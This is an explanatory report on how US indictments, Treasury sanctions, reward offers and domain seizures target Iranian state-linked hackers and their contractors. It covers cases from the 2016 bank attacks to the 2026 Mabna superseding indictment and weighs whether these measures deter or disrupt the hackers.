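# Indictments, sanctions and rewards against Iranian hackers, and whether they deter

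## Who are Iran's state hackers, and what can foreign governments do to them?

Iran's security services hack governments, companies, universities and critics of the regime, mostly to spy and sometimes to destroy. In *Iran's Cyber Threat*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Anderson and Sadjadpour (2018) found little evidence of such hacking before 2007. They also found that most of the victims were Iranians, at home or in the diaspora. Since 2016 the United States has responded by naming the people it holds responsible, charging them with crimes, sanctioning them and offering rewards for information about them. Some of its allies take similar steps.

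Almost all of these people live in Iran, where US officers cannot arrest them, so officials defend the measures on two other grounds. One is deterrence, which means persuading people not to act by making them expect to lose more than they gain. The other is disruption, which means making an operation harder, slower or more expensive without changing anyone's wish to carry it out. Much of the public record about the hackers comes from US charges, which are allegations until proved.

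### The two employers

Two institutions direct most of the hacking. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) is a branch of the armed forces that answers to the supreme leader, not the elected president. The Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) is the civilian intelligence service. The constitution gives intelligence work to the MOIS, but the IRGC has its own intelligence arm, and the US security company Recorded Future judged that this arm could act directly against the ministry's assessments and advice. A foreign government that wants Iran to hack less therefore has to persuade at least two rival organisations.

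The IRGC's main hacking organisation is its Cyber Electronic Command (IRGC-CEC), which older documents call the IRGC Electronic Warfare and Cyber Defense Organization. Its head is Hamid Reza Lashgarian, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Responsible for Malicious Cyber Activities on Critical Infrastructure*. He is also a commander in the Quds Force, the IRGC's arm for operations abroad. The Treasury sanctioned him and five other senior officials after hackers broke into industrial controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. These small computers run pumps and valves in places like waterworks. The hackers put images on the controllers' screens but did not interrupt any critical service.

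The hackers called themselves the CyberAv3ngers and posed as activists protesting against Israel's actions in Gaza. *Beyond Hacktivism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents this as a recurring Iranian pattern. An invented activist or criminal identity like this is called a persona, and it lets the state publish threats and boasts while denying responsibility for them.

The MOIS relies on personas too. *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, a mid-2026 survey by the security company SentinelOne, traces three of them (Handala, Homeland Justice and Karma) to a single MOIS-linked group that destroys data, leaks it and threatens people. Handala claimed responsibility for the March 2026 attack that disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping worldwide at the American company Stryker. Stryker has not said who did it. Other MOIS-linked groups, such as the one researchers call MuddyWater,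 mostly spy and gain access for later use. SentinelOne warns that these labels overlap and that not every link to a sponsor is proven.

### Contractors who also work for themselves

Many of Iran's state hackers work for contractors, nominally private Iranian companies that hack for the IRGC or the MOIS. Anderson and Sadjadpour described teams of no more than ten people who mixed security work, criminal fraud and ordinary software development, so that one firm might design websites for businesses and also break into networks for the government. In Dark Reading's *The No Good, Very Bad Week for Iran's Nation-State Hacking Ops*, an article on the US measures of September 2020, one security executive pointed out that using contractors lets a government disown the hackers. Paul Kurtz, a former White House adviser, said it also provides a living for young people with computer skills in a poor economy.

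The Mabna Institute shows how loose the ties between hackers and the state can be. On 18 August 2026 prosecutors in New York published charges against 17 alleged members of this Tehran company. They allege that it stole research from universities for the IRGC, worked for other Iranian clients, and sold stolen papers to customers in Iran through two websites (Justice Department announcement, reproduced by Iran Watch: *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, 2026). Six days later the Treasury sanctioned five hackers, four of them defendants in that case, and described them as part of a group that the MOIS directs. If both departments are right, the same people have worked for both rival services.

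Some members have also put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*. One allegedly took over a wallet holding more than $30,000 in Bitcoin, and two broke into an Iranian telecommunications company in the spring of 2025. People who break into firms in their own country are not under tight command, so putting pressure on Tehran may not stop them.

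The companies themselves are hard to pin down. Recorded Future's *Leaks and Revelations* (2024) identified four IRGC bodies that hire them: the IRGC-CEC, the Intelligence Organization, a counterintelligence office and the Quds Force. The same people sit on the boards of several firms, and some firms close and reappear under a new name. (Much of this comes from anti-government groups that leak documents and names. Recorded Future could not confirm all of it, and some of the leaks contradict one another.)

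Some of these hackers are not freelancers but work within a military hierarchy. In October 2025 someone leaked internal papers from APT35, a long-running Iranian group that researchers also call Charming Kitten. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) found that the papers described a military bureaucracy with quotas, where operators filed monthly reports on hours worked, tasks completed and phishing success rates, and supervisors signed the reviews. The two groups can also overlap. In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Four Iranian Nationals for Multi-Year Cyber Campaign*, prosecutors said that one of the four had worked for an IRGC electronic warfare and cyber defence unit during the alleged conspiracy. Someone in a chain of command probably has much less choice than a freelancer, who can weigh a fee against the chance of ever living abroad.

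### Why arrests are rare

States normally hand over suspects through extradition, a legal process that usually rests on a treaty. Iran has no extradition treaty with the United States, so a hacker who stays in Iran is safe from US courts. If he travels, he risks extradition from any country willing to grant a US request.

A few hackers have misjudged the risk of arrest abroad. Turkish authorities arrested Nima Golestaneh in November 2013, and Golestaneh was in US custody 15 months later, The Washington Times (2016) reported; a pardon followed in a prisoner exchange in January 2016. On 25 June 2026, police in Montenegro detained Amir Barati, one of the 17 Mabna defendants, on holiday in the coastal town of Kotor. *Iranian accused of hacking American universities extradited from Montenegro* (Greig, 2026) reports that Montenegro had sent him to the United States by 1 October. Barati had already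 left Iran and become a Turkish citizen. Some state hackers appear to be coerced. The news site Iran International, which Greig cites, reported that Iran's intelligence ministry had arrested Barati in 2010 and forced him to work for several years.

Alleged Iranian state hackers are rarely extradited to the US, as Arghire notes in *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US* (2026). When prosecutors announced the first Mabna charges in 2018, FBI deputy director David Bowdich said that arrests would be difficult but not impossible. If arrests failed, he promised "naming and shaming, sanctions, and a lot of publicity", a line that Iran International quoted after Barati's arrest in *Iranian wanted in US over IRGC-linked hacking case arrested in Montenegro* (2026).

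### The measures

Five instruments do most of this work.

- An indictment is a formal criminal charge that a US grand jury, a panel of citizens, approves after hearing the prosecutors' evidence. It may stay sealed (secret) until prosecutors choose to publish it, and a superseding indictment replaces an earlier one in the same case, often with more defendants or charges.
- A designation puts a person or company on the sanctions list of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). It freezes whatever they own within US reach and bars Americans from dealing with them. Secondary sanctions extend the threat to foreigners who do business with a sanctioned party or sector.
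- A reward offer comes from the State Department's Rewards for Justice programme, which pays up to $10 million for information on state-directed hackers. In 2024, as Alhurra reported, it made that offer for the same six IRGC-CEC officials whom the Treasury had sanctioned.
- Attribution means identifying who carried out an operation and, if a government chooses, saying so. In a joint public attribution several agencies or governments say it together, often with technical advice. On 7 April 2026 six US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were tampering with industrial controllers in American water, energy and government facilities.
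- A domain seizure takes away a web address. US authorities obtain a court's permission and then take control of the address, so that the hackers can no longer publish there.

### One week in September 2020

Governments rarely use these instruments alone. The clearest early example of combining them came in the week of 14 September 2020, which the Department of Justice (2020) summarized in a release on "coordinated actions to disrupt and deter" Iranian hacking.

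| Date | Who acted | What they published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 September | FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | A technical advisory on an Iran-based hacker group targeting US federal agencies |
| 15 September | Prosecutors in Massachusetts | Charges against an Iranian and a stateless Palestinian for defacing US-hosted websites after a US strike killed the Quds Force's commander, Qasem Soleimani |
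| 16 September | Prosecutors in New Jersey | Charges against two Iranians for stealing hundreds of terabytes of data, some of it for the government and some for sale |
| 17 September | Prosecutors in Virginia, with the FBI | Charges against three Iranians for stealing aerospace and satellite technology on the IRGC's orders, and a notice to industry on their methods |
| 17 September | Treasury, with the FBI | Sanctions on 45 people and the MOIS front company Rana Intelligence Computing, and an alert describing Rana's malware |

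Although described as "coordinated", the package covered a mix of actors: the IRGC, the MOIS and two people whose alleged motive was revenge for the killing of Soleimani. The release did not claim that either service had directed those two. The documents also had different readers. Network administrators can immediately use a description of Rana's malware to check their systems for it. An indictment doesn't protect computers, and its readers are the accused, their colleagues, their employers and the public.

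The pattern held in August 2026, when prosecutors published the new Mabna charges. The State Department offered a reward for the whereabouts of five of the defendants the same day, and the Treasury imposed sanctions within the week.

### The political setting

Relations between the two countries changed several times during this period. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions. In June 2025 Israel went to war with Iran for twelve days, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The present war began at the end of February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes that hit parts of both the IRGC and the MOIS, according to Trellix's *The Iranian Cyber Capability 2026*. SecurityWeek's *Iran Readied Cyberattack Capabilities for Response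 Prior to Epic Fury* reports that Iranian hacking increased immediately.

### Four aims under two words

The "deter" in "disrupt and deter" covers three audiences, and officials switch between them: every hacker in Iran, the Iranian state, and the person named in a measure. In the September 2020 release, the FBI's Terry Wade warned that "no cyber actor" should expect to attack American networks without personal risk. John Demers, then the Justice Department's head of national security, accused the Iranian state of complicity. OFAC's standard text, which accompanied the sanctions on the IRGC-CEC officials, addresses the person named. It says that sanctions aim to change behaviour, not to punish, and explains how a listed person can apply to be removed. A measure could succeed with any one of these audiences and fail with the other two.

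Deterring the named person is the easiest kind of deterrence to check, at least when it fails. If prosecutors charge someone in 2018 and charge them again for hacking done in 2023, and the second charge is true, the first did not stop them. Success is much harder to establish, because a hacker who has quit looks the same from outside as one who has changed aliases and become more careful.

Deterrence of other hackers is even harder to detect, because a programmer who turns down a job with a contractor never appears in anyone's logs. Evidence would have to come from contractors that cannot fill posts or must pay more, from leaked personnel files, or from the testimony of people who emigrated. Anderson and Sadjadpour thought that indictments might at least discourage talented people who hoped to travel or emigrate. Recorded Future went further in 2024 and judged it likely that US charges make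 it harder for contractors to recruit openly. Its main evidence is that firms close and rebrand after being named, which shows that the publicity bothers them but not that anyone refused to work there.

Indictments, sanctions and rewards deter the Iranian state if it hacks less than it would have without them, which is hard to establish. Disruptive Iranian attacks on the United States subsided in the middle of the 2010s, and in March 2016 the Justice Department published its first big indictment of IRGC contractors, over attacks on American banks. But Anderson and Sadjadpour attribute the decline to the nuclear deal, which came before the indictment and gave Tehran a reason for restraint. The war creates the opposite problem, since a surge of attacks from a country under bombardment is weak evidence about whether indictments work in peacetime. Useful evidence would be a change in hacking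 that follows the measures rather than the politics, or a difference between groups that were named and similar groups that were not.

Disruption is the easiest of the four to measure, by how long a group stays offline, which tools it abandons and what it has to rebuild. In March 2026 the Justice Department seized four domains belonging to Handala and related MOIS personas. SentinelOne found that Handala and Homeland Justice then set up new sites and channels, and that Handala kept up its public messaging throughout. The seizure made some work for them but evidently did not change their minds, which disruption does not have to do.

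Experts disagree about how much indictments and sanctions disrupt state hackers, but none of those cited here claimed that an indictment by itself would deter the Iranian state. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, told Dark Reading that indictments and sanctions do not, on their own, change the choices of leaders in Iran, Russia or China. He still thought them useful because they make hackers work harder to stay hidden and may delay their next operation. Anderson and Sadjadpour called such measures "more symbolic than disruptive" because the groups are so small.

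Releasing sanctions and technical details together makes the disagreement harder to settle. Anderson and Sadjadpour also observed that Iranian groups often drop a piece of malware as soon as someone publicly ties it to Tehran. If Rana's hackers replaced their tools after 17 September 2020, the FBI's technical alert would be enough to explain it, even without the sanctions announced against 45 people that day.

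## What does a US indictment do when the accused is in Iran?

An indictment is meant to bring someone to trial, but US courts do not start a criminal trial unless the defendant is present. If the accused stays in Iran, prosecutors have a charge and an arrest warrant, both of which can last for decades, but no jury tests the evidence. What the charge can still achieve depends partly on how prosecutors built it and partly on when they let the accused find out about it.

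### From a break-in to a warrant

A case usually begins when a victim reports a hack to the FBI, or when the FBI tells a victim about a hack it had not noticed. Investigators need the victim's network logs, copies of the malware and any phishing emails. They also need bills showing the victim's losses, because some hacking offences become felonies only when losses exceed $5,000. With a court's approval, they can make US companies hand over email, cloud and search records. To get data from a server abroad, they generally have to ask that country's authorities.

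The charges against Sina Gholinejad, an Iranian who helped extort American cities with the Robbinhood ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), give an idea of what this work produces. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sina Gholinejad* (2024) lists the dates on which the group rented servers in Bulgaria and the Netherlands. It also alleges that Gholinejad did online research for the ransom note on 3 March 2019, five weeks before the group attacked Gresham, Oregon, and again between 4 and 7 May, while the group was inside Baltimore's network and about to lock it. A dated record of what one person looked up can come close to identifying who carried out an attack, which malware rarely does.

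Prosecutors then take their evidence to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens. At least 12 must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the accused committed the crime. This standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The grand jury meets in secret and does not hear from the defence. If it approves the charge, the court can issue an arrest warrant and, at the prosecutors' request, seal the indictment.

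Filing the charge also keeps the statute of limitations from running out. Federal prosecutors generally have five years after a crime to bring an indictment, and once they have done so, the case can stay open for as long as the accused stays away. For a conspiracy, the five years normally run from its last act, so one charge can cover much older acts. This is how prosecutors could publish a case in 2024 about hacking that allegedly began in 2016.

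Prosecutors also have to decide where a trial would take place, which is awkward when the accused acted entirely from abroad. US law allows crimes committed abroad to be tried in whichever district officers first bring the defendant to. Prosecutors in North Carolina used this rule to charge Gholinejad over the attack on Baltimore, Maryland, by stating in the indictment that he would first be brought to their district.

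### What prosecutors have to prove

Most of the cases rest on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The Act is the main US hacking law and contains several offences. It covers any "protected computer", a term that includes nearly every machine on the internet.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Usual maximum sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
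| Unauthorised access (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | The accused deliberately got into a computer without permission and obtained information. It is a felony if the motive was profit, if the access served another crime, or if the information was worth over $5,000 | 5 years |
| Damage (same act) | The accused knowingly sent code or commands and meant to cause damage. It is a felony if losses reach $5,000 in a year or the damage affects at least ten protected computers | 10 years |
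| Extortion (same act) | The accused demanded money in connection with damage that was meant to make the extortion possible | 5 years |
| Wire fraud | The accused took part in a scheme to get money or property by deception, and used electronic communications across state or national borders | 20 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | The accused knowingly used a real person's identifying details, without authority, while committing another listed felony such as wire fraud | 2 years, mandatory and on top of any other sentence |

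A single phishing campaign can break all three laws. In the Mabna case, the hackers allegedly tricked professors into giving up their passwords (wire fraud), used them to enter university systems (unauthorised access), and in doing so posed as the professors (identity theft). Prosecutors usually add a charge of conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit the crime. This charge lets them prosecute the manager who assigned the work and the colleague who rented the servers, as well as the person who broke in.

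None of the offences in the table requires proof that a government was involved, so prosecutors can describe the IRGC's role at length in an indictment and win a conviction without proving any of it. An exception came in September 2024, when prosecutors charged three men over the hacking of Donald Trump's presidential campaign. One charge was material support for a terrorist organisation, which requires prosecutors to prove a link to the IRGC. They could bring that charge because the State Department had put the IRGC on its terrorism list in 2019.

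Charging alleged spies with fraud can make them easier to extradite. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and almost every country punishes fraud and computer break-ins. Many treaties also exclude political offences, of which espionage is a standard example.

### Publishing the charge or keeping it secret

Once they have a warrant, prosecutors must decide whether to unseal the indictment or keep it secret so that the suspect does not learn of the charges and avoid traveling. If they unseal it, the FBI can put out a wanted poster with the suspect's photograph and aliases, and other departments can add sanctions or a reward. When New Jersey prosecutors charged two Iranians in September 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice declared them fugitives wanted by the FBI.

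If prosecutors keep the charge sealed, they can wait for the suspect to travel abroad. They can still alert foreign police through an Interpol red notice, which asks police to find someone and hold them pending extradition. A red notice is not an arrest warrant, and each country decides what legal force to give it. Most red notices are visible only to police, so the suspect may not know about them. Interpol's constitution bars it from political and military matters, which is another reason to charge fraud rather than spying.

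The arrest in Montenegro of Amir Barati, a Mabna defendant, shows how the secret route works. The Geopost, a Balkan news site, noted after the arrest that his name had not appeared in any published US cybercrime indictment. According to *Crna Gora izručila SAD-u muškarca osumnjičenog za hakerske napade* (2026), by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna, the Americans had issued a warrant, and Interpol's bureau in the capital, Podgorica, found Barati with the help of police in Kotor. The High Court in Podgorica then approved the extradition. Montenegro announced the handover 98 days after the arrest. Its police said their work with the FBI had led to the arrest, over three years, of seven people wanted by US authorities.

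American prosecutors unsealed the new Mabna indictment 54 days after Barati's arrest. Secrecy was less useful by then because the other defendants could read about him in the news. Vicens (2026) reports in *DOJ unseals new charges against 17 hackers in Iran-backed campaign* that Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, presented the charges as revealing "the broader network".

Gholinejad's case followed a similar path. Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on 4 April 2024, US authorities arrested him early in 2025, and by 27 May he had pleaded guilty.

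Surprise seems to matter a great deal in making arrests. In the cases listed below, the only two people known to have reached the United States are Barati and Gholinejad, and prosecutors had not publicly charged either man before his arrest. There is no public record that anyone they had already named was arrested. This doesn't prove that secrecy works better, because nobody outside the government knows how many sealed charges remain against suspects who never travel. Public charges can also restrict a hacker who is never caught, because he may stay in Iran to avoid arrest.

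### The bank attacks and the dam

The first big test of the public approach came on 24 March 2016, when prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against seven Iranians. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians For Conducting Coordinated Campaign* alleges that the men worked for two contractors, ITSecTeam and Mersad, which the IRGC sponsored.

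Both companies allegedly carried out distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of computers flood a website with traffic until real customers can't get through. The men first infected other people's computers with malware to build botnets, which are networks they could command remotely, and then used them to attack the websites of 46 companies, most of them in finance. The attacks began in about December 2011 and were sporadic until September 2012. After that they came nearly every week until May 2013, between Tuesday and Thursday, during American business hours. At times the traffic reached 140 gigabits per second. Hundreds of thousands of customers lost access to their accounts online, and the banks spent tens of millions of dollars dealing with the attacks. The hackers did not steal customer data.

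One of the seven, Hamid Firoozi, was also charged with repeatedly getting into the control system of the Bowman Dam, a small dam in Rye, New York, between 28 August and 18 September 2013. He could read the water level and temperature and the status of the sluice gate, which controls the flow. This access would normally have let him operate the gate too, but someone had disconnected the gate by hand for maintenance. Prosecutors did not accuse him of trying to open it.

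The indictment describes each man's alleged role. Ahmad Fathi ran ITSecTeam and supervised its share of the attacks. Firoozi obtained and managed servers there, and Amin Shokohi helped build the botnet and wrote malware for it. At Mersad, the co-founders Sadegh Ahmadzadegan and Omid Ghaffarinia managed the botnet and wrote code for it, Sina Keissar obtained servers, and Nader Saedi wrote scripts that searched for vulnerable machines to add to it.

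The prosecutors' announcement does not explain how they identified the men, but it contains some clues. Three of the Mersad men had hacker nicknames (Nitr0jen26, PLuS and Turk Server) and a past in a hacking group called Sun Army. Some had also left a trail by seeking a reputation: Ahmadzadegan and Ghaffarinia had claimed credit for breaking into NASA servers in February 2012, and Saedi advertised himself as an expert in denial-of-service attacks. Firoozi and Keissar had to obtain servers, and hosting companies keep customer records. Shokohi allegedly received credit towards his compulsory military service for his hacking. Network traffic would not reveal that, so it probably came from another kind of source. The credit also complicates the idea of deterring him, because a young man who has to serve anyway may be choosing between hacking and ordinary military service.

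Each man faced up to ten years in prison for conspiracy, and Firoozi faced up to five more on the dam charge. James Comey, then the FBI's director, promised that by naming people and countries "we will change behavior". Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Hossein Jaberi Ansari, rejected the charges, saying the United States was in no position to charge Iranians without documentary evidence and that Iran had never supported dangerous acts in cyberspace. The United States Institute of Peace's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks* quotes his reply.

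No arrests followed the indictment. In September 2017 the Treasury sanctioned all seven men and ITSecTeam. The attacks on the banks had ended 34 months before the indictment, so it could only have affected later operations or the men's own plans. Ahmadzadegan was 23 when prosecutors published his name, and the warrant could restrict his travel for the rest of his life.

### The cases since 2016

The table lists the main hacking cases against Iranians that US prosecutors made public from 2016 to the end of 2026. Employers and dates are as prosecutors alleged. The gap is the time from the first alleged act to the publication of the charges.

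| Published | Case | People charged | Alleged employer or client | Alleged hacking | Gap | Arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mar 2016 | Bank attacks and Bowman Dam | 7 | ITSecTeam and Mersad, for the IRGC | 2011–2013 | 4 years | 0 |
| Jul 2017 | Theft of weapons-design software from a Vermont company | 2 | Own business, with customers in Iran's government and military | 2007–2013 | 10 years | 0 |
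| Nov 2017 | Extortion of the television company HBO | 1 | None for this hack | 2017 | 6 months | 0 |
| Mar 2018 | Mabna Institute | 9 | Mabna, for the IRGC and others | 2013–2017 | 5 years | 0 |
| Nov 2018 | SamSam ransomware | 2 | None | 2015–2018 | 3 years | 0 |
| Feb 2019 | Monica Witt and four hackers | 5 | IRGC | 2014–2015 | 5 years | 0 |
| Sep 2020 | Website defacements after Soleimani's death | 2 | None | 2020 | 8 months | 0 |
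| Sep 2020 | Data thefts, New Jersey case | 2 | Themselves, and at times Iran's government | From 2013 | 7 years | 0 |
| Sep 2020 | Aerospace and satellite technology | 3 | IRGC | 2015–2019 | 5 years | 0 |
| Nov 2021 | Interference in the 2020 US election | 2 | Emennet Pasargad, a contractor | 2020 | 1 year | 0 |
| Sep 2022 | Ransom attacks | 3 | None in the indictment; the Treasury linked them to the IRGC | From 2020 | 2 years | 0 |
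| Apr 2024 | Attacks on US companies and government departments | 4 | Contractors; one man also worked for an IRGC cyber unit | 2016–2021 | 8 years | 0 |
| Sep 2024 | Hack of the Trump campaign | 3 | IRGC | 2020–2024 | 5 years | 0 |
| May 2025 | Gholinejad, Robbinhood ransomware | 1 | None | 2019–2024 | 6 years | 1 |
| Aug 2026 | Mabna Institute, superseding indictment | 17, of whom 8 were new | Mabna, for the IRGC and others | From 2013 | 13 years | 1 |

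Monica Witt, an American and former Air Force counterintelligence specialist, defected to Iran in 2013. Prosecutors allege that she gave Iran information about her former colleagues, and that four Iranian hackers then targeted some of them with fake online accounts and malware. In the SamSam case, two men allegedly locked the computers of more than 200 victims, including hospitals and the city of Atlanta, and collected about $6 million in ransom. Prosecutors described it as a crime for profit and did not allege that the state was involved.

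The ransom case of September 2022 is harder to classify. The victims included a domestic violence shelter in Pennsylvania, an odd target for an intelligence service. Prosecutors did not allege that the three men had attacked it for the government, but the Treasury sanctioned them the day the charges were announced as part of a group affiliated with the IRGC. Both accounts can be true if the men worked for the IRGC and also extorted victims for their own profit.

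Nine of the 15 cases took about five years or more to become public, counting from the first alleged act. Extortion and other noisy attacks tended to produce charges sooner. HBO knew that it had a problem when someone demanded about $6 million in Bitcoin, and prosecutors named a suspect within months. The victims of spying may notice nothing for years, and investigators may prefer to keep watching a spy whom they have found. (Gholinejad's case is an exception among the ransomware cases, partly because it stayed sealed for about a year.)

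The time since the last alleged act may matter more for deterrence. The four men in the April 2024 case allegedly stopped in 2021, and the hackers in the Witt case allegedly stopped in 2015, nearly four years before the charges. A punishment that comes that late can't interrupt the operation, and a hacker deciding whether to take a job has little reason to think about it. Prosecutors moved much faster in some cases, publishing the SamSam indictment about two months after the last attack they described and the first Mabna indictment about three months after the alleged university campaign ended.

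### Who has reached a US court

The rows add up to 54 defendants, counting only the eight new names in the last one. Behzad Mesri appears in three cases (HBO, Witt and the 2026 Mabna indictment), so there are 52 individuals. Two of them have reached the United States, and only Gholinejad is known to have appeared in court.

The count looks worse for the US government without the ordinary criminals. About 40 of the 52 allegedly worked for the IRGC or for companies that hacked for the state. Another seven allegedly mixed private business with state customers or connections. The remaining five are the two SamSam defendants, the two accused of defacing websites, and Gholinejad, and prosecutors did not allege that the state directed any of them. The only conviction came from this smallest group. Barati is the only person from the largest group to reach the United States.

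Gholinejad admitted taking part in a five-year scheme that caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. Baltimore lost more than $19 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The other victims included the cities of Greenville and Yonkers, a medical group and an irrigation district in California. The indictment describes a scheme to make money from ransoms and does not allege that anyone in Tehran ordered the attacks. The case shows that US officers can catch an Iranian hacker, but it is little evidence that they can catch one who works for the state.

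Turkish police arrested Nima Golestaneh in 2013. He is not in the table because his case began earlier. The Washington Times reported that he supplied foreign servers for a break-in at an American defence contractor in October 2012, and that the FBI asked Interpol to watch for him. He pleaded guilty in the United States. In 2017 prosecutors charged his two alleged partners (the Vermont case in the table) and said one of them had sold the stolen software to Iranian universities, the military and the government. Golestaneh seems to have been a supplier to a private business that served the state, not a state employee.

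The prisoner exchange of January 2016 freed him about 26 months after his arrest, a way out that an ordinary fraudster would not have had. A hacker who matters to Tehran can reasonably hope for the same, so even an arrest is less frightening than the maximum sentence suggests.

On paper Barati faces much more. Iran Watch's copy of the prosecutors' announcement lists him in seven of the 14 counts, with maximum sentences that add up to 77 years, although judges usually impose far less. ABC News' *Iranian national extradited to US by Montenegro over alleged $3.4B cyberattack case* (2026) wrongly presents the $3.4 billion as an estimate of damage, as did Montenegro's police. In the announcement, it is the amount American universities spent on buying and accessing such research. The prosecutors estimate that victims paid more than $20 million to investigate and repair break-ins, but that figure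 covers a separate set of attacks on companies and government bodies, for which they charged three other defendants.

When Radio Slobodna Evropa, the Balkan service of Radio Free Europe, published *Crna Gora izručila SAD-u iranskog hakera optuženog za cyber napade* in early October 2026, it was not publicly known whether Barati had appeared before a judge. The court in New York and the Justice Department had not answered the broadcaster's questions. If he goes to trial, prosecutors will have to prove the phishing, the stolen passwords and his part in both, but not that the IRGC ordered any of it.

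## How do Treasury sanctions reach a hacker or a contractor?

OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, can put a hacker on its list without catching him and without a grand jury, a judge or a hearing. People and companies he deals with, such as bankers, hosting companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and victims, then have to stop dealing with him, so the harm to him depends on how much he needs them.

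### What a listing does

Any American who holds a listed person's frozen property must report it to OFAC. The owner keeps title to the property but can't use or sell it. Unless OFAC grants a licence, the ban on dealings covers services as well as payments, including payments that only pass through the United States. This affects many dollar transfers between two foreign countries, because banks often settle them through New York.

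If listed people own at least half of a company, OFAC treats it as blocked even when the company itself isn't listed, so they can't avoid sanctions by trading through it. OFAC adds their shares together, so two listed people with 25 percent each are enough. Control without ownership doesn't trigger the rule, so a listed man could run a firm that his cousin owns on paper without the firm being automatically blocked. To block it, OFAC has to list the firm separately, which it can do on grounds of control. OFAC did something like this in September 2022 with Afkar System, a contractor it tied to the company's managing director, Ahmad Khatibi.

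OFAC can fine a company for dealing with a listed person even if the company didn't know it was doing so. Foreigners can also break the rules by causing an American to break them. If a foreign bank knowingly handles a significant transaction for certain listed parties, the Treasury can impose secondary sanctions by restricting or closing the bank's correspondent accounts, which are the accounts at US banks that it uses to make payments in dollars.

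Losing access to American banks can ruin a foreign bank. In August 2026 the Treasury proposed cutting off the five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank. It accused them of processing about $1.8 billion for 103 companies with possible ties to Iran's covert banking networks. The Treasury used a separate money-laundering law for this, but the threat is the same. Many institutions that faced such a proposal shut down before it became final, according to the law firm Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). A banker in Dubai has little reason to take that risk for a hacker's account.

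### How much proof OFAC needs

OFAC sanctions people by administrative decision, which requires only a reasonable basis in its own files, not the criminal standard of proof. Its sources include other US agencies, foreign governments, United Nations expert panels and press reports, according to a guide from ACSS (2017), an association of sanctions specialists. It can also rely on classified information that the listed person never sees.

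The lower standard lets OFAC name many more people. On 14 September 2022 OFAC listed ten men over a series of ransomware attacks, and prosecutors charged three of them. In September 2020 OFAC listed 45 employees of Rana Intelligence Computing for supporting the MOIS, without having to connect each one to a particular break-in. This approach is useful against an organisation because it also reaches managers and programmers who left few traces on victims' computers. The lower standard also makes mistakes more likely, and nobody tests the evidence unless the listed person objects.

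Someone who objects to a listing can ask OFAC for a document explaining it and then petition for removal. Both requests go through an online portal that opened in June 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*. The law firm Thompson Hine's *OFAC Launches New Portal for Requesting Removal from a Sanctions List* (2026) gives two grounds for removal: the original basis was insufficient, or the circumstances have changed. Promises of reform are not enough by themselves. They work best alongside evidence that the conduct has stopped or is unlikely to recur, according to Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026). If OFAC refuses, the person can apply again with new evidence or arguments. They can also sue, but US judges usually defer to OFAC.

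OFAC removes some people from its sanctions list every year. It says it wants to change behaviour, so removal ought to be the reward for a hacker who quits. For someone living in Iran, though, the procedure looks dangerous. The petition should include a mailing address and proof of identity, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), and the most convincing evidence would probably be an account of whom he worked for and how he left. Sending that to the US Treasury during a war could get him imprisoned. Even if his petition succeeded, he would still live under the general US embargo, which bars Americans from most dealings with Iran.

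### The legal authorities

OFAC gets its power over hackers mostly from executive orders, which are presidential directives with the force of law. Each order defines a different group of people OFAC may list, and four orders matter most here.

| Executive order | Whom OFAC can list | What it adds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13694 (2015, since amended) | People responsible for harmful hacking from abroad, people who knowingly profit from stolen data or money, and their supporters | It covers criminals as well as spies, with no need to show a link to a government | Ten men accused of ransomware attacks, 2022 |
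| 13224 (2001, since amended) | Terrorist organisations, their leaders, and people who act for them or support them | OFAC can rely on a link to the IRGC and does not have to show that a particular hack did harm | Two IRGC-CEC front companies, 2024 |
| 13606 (2012) | People and bodies involved in using technology for serious human rights abuses in Iran or Syria | It covers surveillance of Iranians, even when there is no American victim | The IRGC-CEC, 2018 |
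| 13902 (2020) | Anyone who operates in certain sectors of Iran's economy, and their supporters | OFAC needs no evidence of hacking or of work for the security services | Three cryptocurrency exchanges, 2026 |

Amendments in 2025 made the first order easier to use. When OFAC listed the MOIS in 2022, it had to find a "significant threat" to national security. Now any "threat" is enough, as the Treasury Department's August 2026 findings against five hackers show.

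Once a ministry or company is on the sanctions list, OFAC can add people for working on its behalf, and then add others for working for those people. In April 2024 it listed a front company for acting for the IRGC-CEC and, on the same day, a man for acting for that company. OFAC can often choose which executive order to use. It listed the Rana employees under a fifth order, 13553, which deals with human rights abuses in Iran, although the Treasury also accused them of hacking airlines.

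### The main designations

Along with Rana and its employees, OFAC listed APT39, the name security researchers had given the hacking group. Its targets included dissidents, journalists, environmentalists, refugees and students, according to official statements collected in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Hackers* (2020). The MOIS allegedly arrested some of these people and subjected them to physical and psychological intimidation. Rana also hacked or tried to hack about 15 American companies, mostly travel companies whose records could help the ministry follow people abroad.

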